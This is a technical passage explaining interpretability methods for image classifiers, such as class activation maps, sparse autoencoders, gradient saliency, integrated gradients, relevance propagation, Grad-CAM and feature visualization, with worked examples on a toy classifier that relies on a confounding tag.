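The values of the class activation map, M_c, add up to the class score, so each value is its position's contribution to that score. If the object and tag in the toy example lay at different positions in an image, the activation maps would contain 0.4 at the object and 1.5 at the tag, whereas the class activation map would contain 0.4 and 3.0.

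Because the weights differ between classes, one photograph produces a different map for each class. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

The sum is exact only at the last convolutional layer. The maps in Zhou and colleagues' networks are 13 × 13 or 14 × 14, and each activation depends on a larger area of the photograph than the block that represents it, so the highlighted pixels are approximate. The method also requires specific final layers, so Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of existing classifiers, added global average pooling and retrained them. The proportion of images whose correct label was missing from the top five guesses rose from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet and from 19.5% to 26.3% for AlexNet, although adding two layers to AlexNet brought its figure back down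 to 20.9%. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based successor, works without these changes.

Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with the object's true position. With five guesses allowed per image, their best system failed on 37.1% of test images, close to the 34.2% for a version of AlexNet trained on correct boxes. This is good evidence that the maps can locate objects, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a faithful map of a network that relied on a tag would highlight the tag and fail the test.

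### Units that respond to several things

Most of these methods examine one unit at a time, which makes sense only if single units are meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256 outputs of a layer, so that each new output was a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's predictions need not change, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The original units were therefore much easier to interpret than random mixtures, and a network's accuracy does not determine how interpretable its units are.

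Many units respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations.

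Two units could represent three concepts if a phone produced the activations (1, 0), a parrot (0, 1) and a ruler (0.7, 0.7). The first unit would respond to phones and rulers, and the second to parrots and rulers, so identifying a ruler would require both units. This works as long as the concepts rarely appear together, since a phone next to a parrot would produce (1, 1), which looks like a strong response to a ruler.

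In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary, because a unit that appears to mix concepts may detect one coherent pattern for which people have no word. They also prove that a single ReLU unit can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates all examples of the concept from everything else, since the unit is active on only one side of such a boundary. A concept surrounded by others therefore requires several units.

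A sparse autoencoder tries to separate mixed concepts. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. The original network stays unchanged. In the version described by Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, a list of activations v passes through two steps:

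z = ReLU(W_enc (v − b) + c)

v̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder weights W_enc produce the longer list z, and the decoder weights W_dec turn it back into a reconstruction v̂. The constants b and c are biases. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the pattern of activations which that feature adds. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimize

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ × (z1 + z2 + z3 + …)

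The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, scaled by λ. In the example with two units, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from a phone feature and a parrot feature at strength 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, or from one ruler feature at strength 1. Both reconstructions are exact, so the ruler has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller. The Top-K variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest features. A person can then inspect each feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

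Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with text. They scored each unit by how similar its activating images were to one another, using a second network to measure similarity. When the autoencoder had as many features as the original layer had units, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original units. When people judged which of two units had the more uniform top images, their choice matched the score in 79% of cases. But with K = 20, the autoencoder's reconstruction captured only 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's activations, so a viewer who studied only its features would miss the remaining third.

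They also tested whether changing a feature had an effect. They gave LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, a blank white image and asked it for a love poem. As they strengthened a "pencil" feature, the poem turned towards pencils. The language model can therefore use that feature, but forcing it to an unusual strength does not show how much it matters for ordinary images.

Beattie and colleagues used DINOv3, a vision transformer, and a collection of scenes labelled by people to check whether autoencoder features match the labelled concepts. By a fairly lenient standard (an average precision of at least 0.3), a basic autoencoder had a matching feature for 26% of the classes and a refined one for 58%, compared with 8% for principal component analysis, an older technique. In photographs of fish, rare body parts were harder to recover than common ones, so a confounder that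 appears in few images might also be missed.

In a third test, Beattie and colleagues ranked features by how well they distinguished butterflies that mimic each other. For all three pairs of subspecies, the top feature corresponded to a trait that experts already used. This ranking needs labels for the groups but no list of candidate traits, which is useful when nobody knows what to look for. However, all the tests involved known concepts, so they do not show how well people would recognize an unfamiliar one.

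A feature can match a concept's label without representing the concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) note that the match may be due to the background or to two things that tend to occur together, which is a form of confounding. They edited photographs of birds to change one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features changed as expected. For Top-K autoencoders, increasing the size up to 2,048 features improved the match with labels, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply.

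Klotz and colleagues also found that Pach and colleagues' score, when averaged over all features, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They acknowledge that the score was not meant to be averaged this way. Even so, a high average is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned meaningful concepts.

Top-activating examples also don't show which relevant inputs a feature misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied this problem in a language model. They had another model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature, then counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. If vision features behave similarly, one that appears to detect tags may stay inactive for many tagged images, so its inactivity would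 not prove that a tag is absent.

Features can also depend on the random numbers that start an autoencoder's training. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layers of two vision networks and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another autoencoder. Li then ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution and running the remaining layers on the result, which is roughly like covering part of an image with a grey square, but inside the network. A pair passed if the difference between the two ablations' effects on the output was no more than half the size of the first effect. The share that passed ranged from 12% to 70%, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs.

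In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little effect individually, but groups of them span similar sets of directions from run to run. A feature that disappears when the autoencoder is retrained may therefore be one arbitrary way of dividing up something the network does represent.

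## Gradient-based methods: which pixels the output depends on

Occlusion tests one region at a time and can take hundreds of runs of the network for a single map. Computing the gradient with respect to the pixels takes one forward and one backward pass and gives a number for every pixel. However, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and several of the methods below are designed to overcome that limit.

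### From the class score to a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier whose score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written as one long list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a large influence on the score. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, much as a tangent approximates a curve:

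S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the score, and the gradient takes the place of the weights. The saliency map follows in four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Backpropagate from that score to the pixels, which gives each pixel three gradient values, one per colour channel.
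3. Take the absolute value of each.
4. Use the largest of the three as the pixel's brightness.

A pixel with gradients of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue would have a brightness of 0.7.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, so they used the maps to locate it. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as examples of the background, and a segmentation program divided the rest between the two. The method failed on 46.4% of the test images in a 2013 competition, with five guesses allowed per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This is a respectable result given that the network had learned only from image labels, without any object positions.

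The map shows which pixels would change the score most if each changed by the same small amount, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. For the toy classifier's tagged object, both hidden units are active. The object input passes through weights of 1 and 1, and the tag input through weights of 2 and 2, so the gradient is (1, 4). The map is correctly brighter at the tag, but the ratio of 4 to 1 understates the tag's contribution, which is 7.5 times the object's (3.0 against 0.4).

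In a weighted sum, multiplying each weight by its input gives that input's exact contribution. Multiplying the toy network's gradient by its inputs gives 0.9 for the object and 4.0 for the tag. These add up to 4.9 instead of 3.4 because the gradient does not include the 0.5 that each hidden unit subtracts.

### When the tag is absent

For the untagged object, x2 is 0 and the second unit's ReLU receives −0.5. A small increase in x2 leaves the unit's output at zero, so the gradient is (1, 0). Deleting the second unit would not change this gradient, so the map is the same for the faulty classifier as for one that ignores tags. Like the occlusion map of the same image, it highlights only the object, even though adding a full tag would raise the probability from 35% to 92%.

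The gradient is correct, because a small change in x2 has no effect here. But the map doesn't show everything the network can respond to. Maps of tagged images do show the tag, so a developer should look at maps for many images, or cluster them to find recurring patterns.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

The deconvnet that Zeiler and Fergus used to trace activations back to pixels is closely related to the gradient. It starts from one activation, sets the others in that layer to zero and reverses the network's operations layer by layer. Many convolutional networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of each maximum in a "switch", which the deconvnet uses to return the signal to the right place. The deconvnet then applies a ReLU to the signal and passes it through the original filters, flipped horizontally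 and vertically.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that these steps match ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU. Let z be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and g the signal that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass. The three rules, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines them, are:

- Backpropagation passes on g if z is positive, and otherwise 0.
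- The deconvnet passes on g if g is positive, and otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation passes on g if both are positive, and otherwise 0.

Four units cover all the combinations of signs:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input z | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal g | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
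| Guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the backpropagation row is a true gradient. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation for a network without max pooling. The deconvnet's pictures of what that network's higher layers respond to were unrecognizable, and guided backpropagation produced much sharper ones. In FAU's comparison on a photograph of a cat, the deconvnet's picture is noisy, the plain gradient is concentrated on the cat, and guided backpropagation produces a sparse drawing in which the eyes stand out.

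Some of that sharpness comes from discarding information. If the tag counted against the object in the toy classifier, with an output weight of −2, the gradient for the tagged object would be (1, −4). Guided backpropagation would drop the negative signal and return (1, 0), hiding a confounder that lowered the score by 3.0.

The deconvnet has the opposite problem in the original toy example. It returns (1, 4) for every image, including the untagged object and a blank one, because it ignores the forward pass and the signals that reach the two hidden units from the score, 1 and 2, are both positive. This happens to show that the network can respond to tags, but it doesn't explain any particular prediction. In networks with max pooling, the pooling switches make the deconvnet's picture depend on the image.

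### Noise and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of real networks often look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) consider two explanations. The speckle may accurately show which pixels affect the output, or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply that its value at one exact image means little. To look for such fluctuations, they gradually added imperceptible noise to a photograph. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed substantially.

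SmoothGrad averages the maps M of n noisy copies of the image x:

M_smooth(x) = [M(x + noise 1) + M(x + noise 2) + … + M(x + noise n)] / n

Smilkov and colleagues recommend adding noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object, which does not test faithfulness. Their comparison of 200 images is good evidence that averaging removes speckle, but it does not show whether the speckle contained information.

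The noise level can also determine whether a confounder appears. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the toy's untagged object raises x2 above 0.25 in about 11% of the copies, which switches on the second unit. Across all copies, the average gradient is about 0.98 for the object and 0.42 for the tag. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the tag's average falls to 0.02. The toy example overstates what SmoothGrad could do on a photograph, where a tag consists of many pixels and independent noise would almost never produce one by chance.

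Display choices also affect how readable the map is. A few pixels often have such large gradients that the rest of the map looks black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. They also found absolute values clearer for ordinary photographs. A dark ball on a bright background tends to have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are evidence for a ball. Taking absolute values removes this difference, but it also makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it.

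### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can determine the output and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x accounts for the whole output.

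Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that is supposed to contain no evidence, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the network's output, i is one input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's distance from the baseline, which is 2, gives the correct attribution of 1.

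The attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

sum over i of IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

For the toy's tagged object and a baseline of zero, x1 rises from 0 to 0.9. The first unit is active for the last 44.4% of the way, so the object receives 0.9 × 0.444 × 1 = 0.4. The tag rises from 0 to 1, and the second unit is active for the last 75% of the way, so the tag receives 1 × 0.75 × 4 = 3.0. The total is 3.4, the full score. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradients, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions add up to roughly the right total.

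Completeness only constrains the total, so giving the object 3.4 and the tag nothing would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further requirements and prove that, among methods that integrate along one path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

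Reasonable methods can disagree even on a simple function, such as the minimum of two inputs. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero credit x1 with the whole output, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to these values. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, credits each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

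The baseline matters even more for finding confounders. The table repeats the toy calculation with a second baseline, an image that contains only a tag.

| Image | Baseline | Object | Tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged object | Empty | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Tagged object | Tag alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Untagged object | Empty | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Untagged object | Tag alone | 0.4 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

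The untagged object's map doesn't show the confounder if the baseline is empty, and neither does the gradient. With a tagged baseline, the map shows the missing tag as strong evidence against the object, which is the true reason for the error. But only someone who already suspected tags would choose that baseline, and using it means the tagged image's map doesn't show the tag.

A black baseline also gives every black pixel zero attribution, because those pixels do not change along the line from the baseline to the image. Metal is normally white on an X-ray, but Mount Sinai's archive stored some X-rays with black and white reversed. In those images, a fully black metal token would receive no attribution, however much the network relied on it.

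### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the score itself and divide it among the units of the layer below, then divide each unit's share again until the shares reach the pixels. In the basic rule, unit j receives a share of each higher unit i's relevance in proportion to its contribution:

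R_j = sum over i of [ z_ij / (z_i1 + z_i2 + …) × R_i ], where z_ij = w_ij × a_j

Here a_j is the activation of unit j and w_ij is the weight that connects it to unit i. The shares of each R_i add up to R_i, so the total relevance stays the same in every layer:

sum of pixel relevances = … = sum of relevances in the last hidden layer = class score

In the toy example, the tagged object's score of 3.4 splits into 0.4 for the first hidden unit and 3.0 for the second. Each unit has only one input, so the object receives 0.4 and the tag 3.0, the same as with integrated gradients. This calculation gives no share to the constant −0.5 in each hidden unit. If the constants receive shares, the object gets 0.9, the tag gets 4.0, and the constants get −0.5 and −1.0. Both divisions add up to 3.4, so conservation does not determine which is right.

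The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, the denominator is 0.1 and their shares are 50 and −49. A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 in the final layer. In this example, that value shrinks the shares to about 4.55 and −4.45, which are easier to read but add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost.

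Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance maps can differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function. This is a serious fault if the maps are meant to explain how the output depends on the input, but less serious if they are meant to describe a network's internal steps, since those do differ between the two networks.

### Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping requires a network that ends in global average pooling. *Grad-CAM* (2016) removes this restriction by using gradients in place of the output weights. Let A^k be the k-th activation map of a late convolutional layer, with Z positions. The weight of the map for class c is its average gradient:

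α_k = (1/Z) × sum over positions (i, j) of ∂S_c / ∂A^k(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

M(i, j) = ReLU( sum over k of [ α_k × A^k(i, j) ] )

If a network ends in global average pooling, the weights equal those of class activation mapping up to a constant factor. In the toy example, if the object and tag were at different positions, the average gradients would be 1 and 2 and the activations 0.4 and 1.5, so the heatmap would again contain 0.4 and 3.0. If the tag's output weight were −2, its value would be −3.0, and the final ReLU would set it to zero.

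The resolution is coarse because a 7 × 7 grid over a 224 × 224 pixel image has only one value for each block of 32 × 32 pixels. A token smaller than a block would merge with the tissue beside it. Software usually enlarges the grid into a smooth heatmap, which looks more precise than the calculation is. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by combining the heatmap with guided backpropagation, whose sharp lines come partly from discarding negative signals.

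### Adapting the methods to vision transformers

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need only a differentiable network, so they work on vision transformers without changes. Grad-CAM also needs a grid of activations. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each image patch, and the tokens of a late layer form a grid when arranged by patch position. In the original vision transformer, the class score depends on only one extra token in the last block's output. The patch tokens in that output therefore have a gradient of zero, so Grad-CAM has to use the input to the last block.

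*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. One measure was how often a method's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random point did so 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 98% on a convolutional network and 93% on a standard vision transformer, but 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Across all pairs of networks, the average correlation between the methods' rankings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These results measure location, not faithfulness, but they are a good reason not to choose a method for a transformer based on its results on convolutional networks.

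Two papers with the same lead author explain Grad-CAM's failure differently. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the lack of a final spatial map in EfficientViT. The benchmark's researchers found that the model does have one, a 7 × 7 map, so their explanation is more convincing. They attribute the failure to the attention mechanism, which lets every position draw on the whole image. In a sample of 20 images, the map's activations varied about half as much from place to place as those of Swin, another transformer.

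Relevance propagation needs new rules for self-attention. Each new token is a weighted average of values computed from the patches, and the network computes the weights from the image as well. Relevance can therefore pass back through the values and through the weights. AttnLRP, an earlier method, divides it between them. HiLRP treats the weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. In its developers' tests, this preserved 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's treatment, although AttnLRP located objects better on a standard transformer. HiLRP would also assign no relevance to a tag that affected the output only by redirecting attention.

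Many newer transformers also merge patches between layers, and AttnLRP has no rules for those steps. In the HiLRP paper's tests on five such networks, AttnLRP's pixel relevance summed to zero on four and to three times the score on the fifth. The brightest pixel still fell on the object in 80–98% of images, so a viewer would have seen no sign of the fault. HiLRP did better, but its pixel values summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the score. Its conservation is exact only for some internal steps, and its pixel maps do not fully account for the prediction.

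*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends relevance propagation by attaching rules to basic mathematical operations instead of whole layers. Its rules covered 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including every one in a standard vision transformer. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also traces relevance through the position information that a transformer combines with each patch. Its maps cover more of the object than AttnLRP's, which pick out a few patches. Maps built from the position signal alone did about as well as AttnLRP in tests that remove patches, which suggests that a patch's relevance can depend on its position as well as its content.

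*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) presents BiCAM, which maps evidence both for and against a class. Its test removes an image's 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. If the map is good, performance collapses early in the first case and late in the second. On ImageNet, the gap between the two was 0.382 for BiCAM, 0.369 for the related method AGCAM, and 0.340 for relevance propagation. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM came entirely from identifying unimportant patches, as AGCAM was slightly better at finding the important ones.

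### Training networks to have clearer maps

SmoothGrad changes the map without changing the network, whereas Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed the network in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. For a single-layer model, they proved a limit on how much a small change in the image can alter the gradient map. The limit depends on the size of the weights and how sharply the score function curves, so a smoother function should have steadier maps.

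One study used two techniques to make networks smoother. Adversarial training searches for the slight change to each training image that increases the error most, and trains the network on the changed image. Feature-map smoothing blurs the activation maps after the first block of layers, mixes them and adds the result to the originals. Adversarial training alone concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under image noise. However, the maps changed more relative to changes in the network's output, which adding feature-map smoothing partly corrected.

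The researchers then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students saw maps for ten images from each of two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), without knowing which network produced each map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map was sufficient to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table shows these ratings alongside two measurements of the networks. The faithfulness score measures how far accuracy falls after removing the pixels that a map ranks highest, so higher is better.

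| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The ratings rose by more than a point, while faithfulness hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST and improved modestly on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, faithfulness fell from 0.32 to 0.28. The faithfulness of gradient maps rose most, from 0.13 to 0.19, on a set of ten ImageNet classes, where accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 66.6%. Clearer maps were therefore sometimes more faithful, but the gain in clarity was a poor predictor of the gain in faithfulness.

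The students also expressed more trust in the classifications of the two less accurate networks. They saw no accuracy figures, so the maps raised their trust without giving them a way to notice the loss of accuracy. Retraining also changes the weights, which produces a different network. The new network's clear map may be a reason to use it, but it cannot show whether the old network relied on a tag.

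## Optimization-based methods: images made to excite a unit or class

Optimization-based methods change an image by following the gradient for many steps, often thousands, until the image strongly activates a chosen unit or class. The resulting image doesn't have to resemble anything in the training data. It can therefore expose a confounder even when nobody has a photograph that isolates that confounder, but it can also contain patterns that never occur in photographs.

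### Climbing the gradient in image space

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this method under the name activation maximization. They searched for the input x that produces a unit's highest activation h(x) among all inputs of a fixed length ρ:

x* = the x that maximizes h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit on this length, making every pixel more extreme would often raise the activation. For a first-layer unit, the solution is the rescaled filter, so activation maximization extends filter plots to deeper layers.

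Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class scores of a convolutional network and replaced the fixed length with a penalty of strength λ:

I* = the I that maximizes S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The procedure is similar to training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Choose a unit or class and a starting image, usually random noise.
2. Run the network and compute the objective, which is the activation or score minus the penalty.
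3. Backpropagate from the objective to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops rising.

Simonyan and colleagues started from the average training image instead of noise. They also tried maximizing the softmax probability, but the class was harder to see in the results.

Erhan and colleagues studied small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit and were surprised that most runs found roughly the same pattern. With 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer settled on a single solution. Modern classifiers take much larger images, so a synthetic image is usually one of many possible solutions.

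### A tag with no object

For the toy classifier, suppose the objective is S − 2.5 × (x1² + x2²) and the search starts from a half-strength object and a half-visible tag. While the second hidden unit is active, the gradient for the tag is 4 − 5·x2, which is positive until x2 reaches 0.8. The score adds at most 1 to the gradient for x1, and only when x1 is above 0.5, where the penalty subtracts more than 2.5, so the object always fades. Each step in the table is 0.1 times the gradient.

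| Step | x1 (object) | x2 (tag) | S | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.60 | 1.21 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 2.05 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

The search produces an image of a tag with no object, which the classifier labels "object" with a probability of 77%. The highest-scoring real images would be less revealing because they would show both the tag and the object: a tagged object scores 3.4, while a tag alone scores 3.0. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter, also called *Feature Visualization*, describes the same ambiguity for a channel whose top images all contain a dog and a tennis ball.

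The result depends on the starting point and the strength of the penalty. If x2 starts at 0.25 or below, the second unit is inactive, only the penalty affects the tag, and the search ends at a blank image. With λ = 0.25 and a start at (0.6, 0.6), both inputs rise to their maximum of 1, so the object appears as well. With λ = 8 or more, every search ends at a blank image. The missing object in the first result therefore does not mean that the classifier ignores objects.

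The Distill article *Feature Visualization* recommends optimizing several images together and rewarding differences between them. A single image optimized for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images without eyes and with upward curves, which suggested that it detected fur texture instead. Real images broadly confirmed this, including a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Rewarding variety can also introduce irrelevant details, so the results still need to be checked against real images.

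### Why plain optimization produces noise

Without further constraints, the search usually produces fine, high-contrast patterns that strongly activate the unit but look meaningless to a person. One reason is that images contain so many values: a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. If the score's gradient had an average size of 0.01 and stayed constant, changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the score by about 15 points. The changes need not form a shape, because each one raises the score on its own. Adversarial noise, such as the pattern that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon, relies on the same sensitivity.

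*Feature Visualization* also points to layers that move their filters several pixels at a time as a source of checkerboard patterns. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers some pixels twice and their neighbours once. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from each position, which creates a checkerboard in the gradient. Repeated optimization steps then build this pattern into the image.

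Training does little to prevent such solutions. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) note in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that a classifier's behaviour is essentially unspecified outside the natural images used to train it.

### What each remedy adds

Researchers therefore add regularizers, which are penalties or constraints that favour more natural images.

| Remedy | What it discourages | Side effect |
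|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | Extreme pixel values | Treats pixels separately, so fine noise can remain |
| Total variation | Differences between neighbouring pixels | Weakens real edges and textures |
| Random shifts, rotations and scaling | Patterns that work only in one exact position | Can hide a preferred orientation |
| Learned image prior | Images unlike the photographs that the prior learned from | Can add details unrelated to the network under study |

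Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row, the penalty is the sum of |difference|^β, where β controls how strongly it penalizes large jumps. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 have the same norm, so a norm penalty is equal for both. Total variation is 5 for the first row and 1 for the second, so it favours the single edge over the stripes.

With β = 1, the gradual row 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 has a total variation of 1, the same as the clean edge. With β = 2, the gradual row's total variation falls to 0.2 while the edge's stays at 1, so the penalty is lower for a blur than for an edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) saw this effect in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. Their images contained isolated spikes at β = 1, while β = 2 removed the spikes but left the images washed out.

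Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions barely builds up over many steps. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2015 experiments, random shifts produced larger and crisper structures for the class "tree frog". FAU warns that this remedy often suppresses orientation, even when it is informative.

The method in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The method also represents the image as a sum of waves rather than as separate pixels, scaled so that broad patterns can change as readily as fine ones. The article leaves open whether this only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

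A learned prior is a model trained on real images. For example, a generator network can turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the search can adjust that list instead of the pixels. This produces the most realistic results, but a viewer cannot easily tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. *Feature Visualization* places the remedies on a spectrum from no regularization to selecting real photographs. As the prior gets stronger, it determines more of the picture, and the correlations found in photographs return. A generator trained only on images of tagged objects might be unable to produce a tag by itself, even if the classifier detected only the tag.

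### Dumbbells and DeepDream

This trade-off affects how to interpret the images by Mordvintsev and colleagues of dumbbells with an arm attached. The search started from random noise, and the prior required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This prior contains no information about arms, so the arm most likely came from the network. If they had used a generator trained on photographs of weightlifters, the arm could have come from the generator.

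The images are therefore good evidence that arms raise the network's dumbbell score, but they do not show by how much. Covering the arm in the synthetic image and measuring the score again would give an estimate. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A search of the training photographs could check this.

DeepDream applies the method to whole layers. It starts from a photograph and changes it to increase the sum of the squared activations in one layer. The derivative of a² is 2a, so units that are already strongly active get the most weight in each step. If part of a cloud weakly activates units that respond to birds, each step makes the cloud more birdlike and those units more active, until a detailed bird appears. Early layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while later ones add objects.

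DeepDream images partly reflect the training data. A network trained mostly on animals, for example, fills clouds with animals. The images also depend on the starting photograph (horizons tend to turn into towers and pagodas), so DeepDream is less useful for investigating one class.

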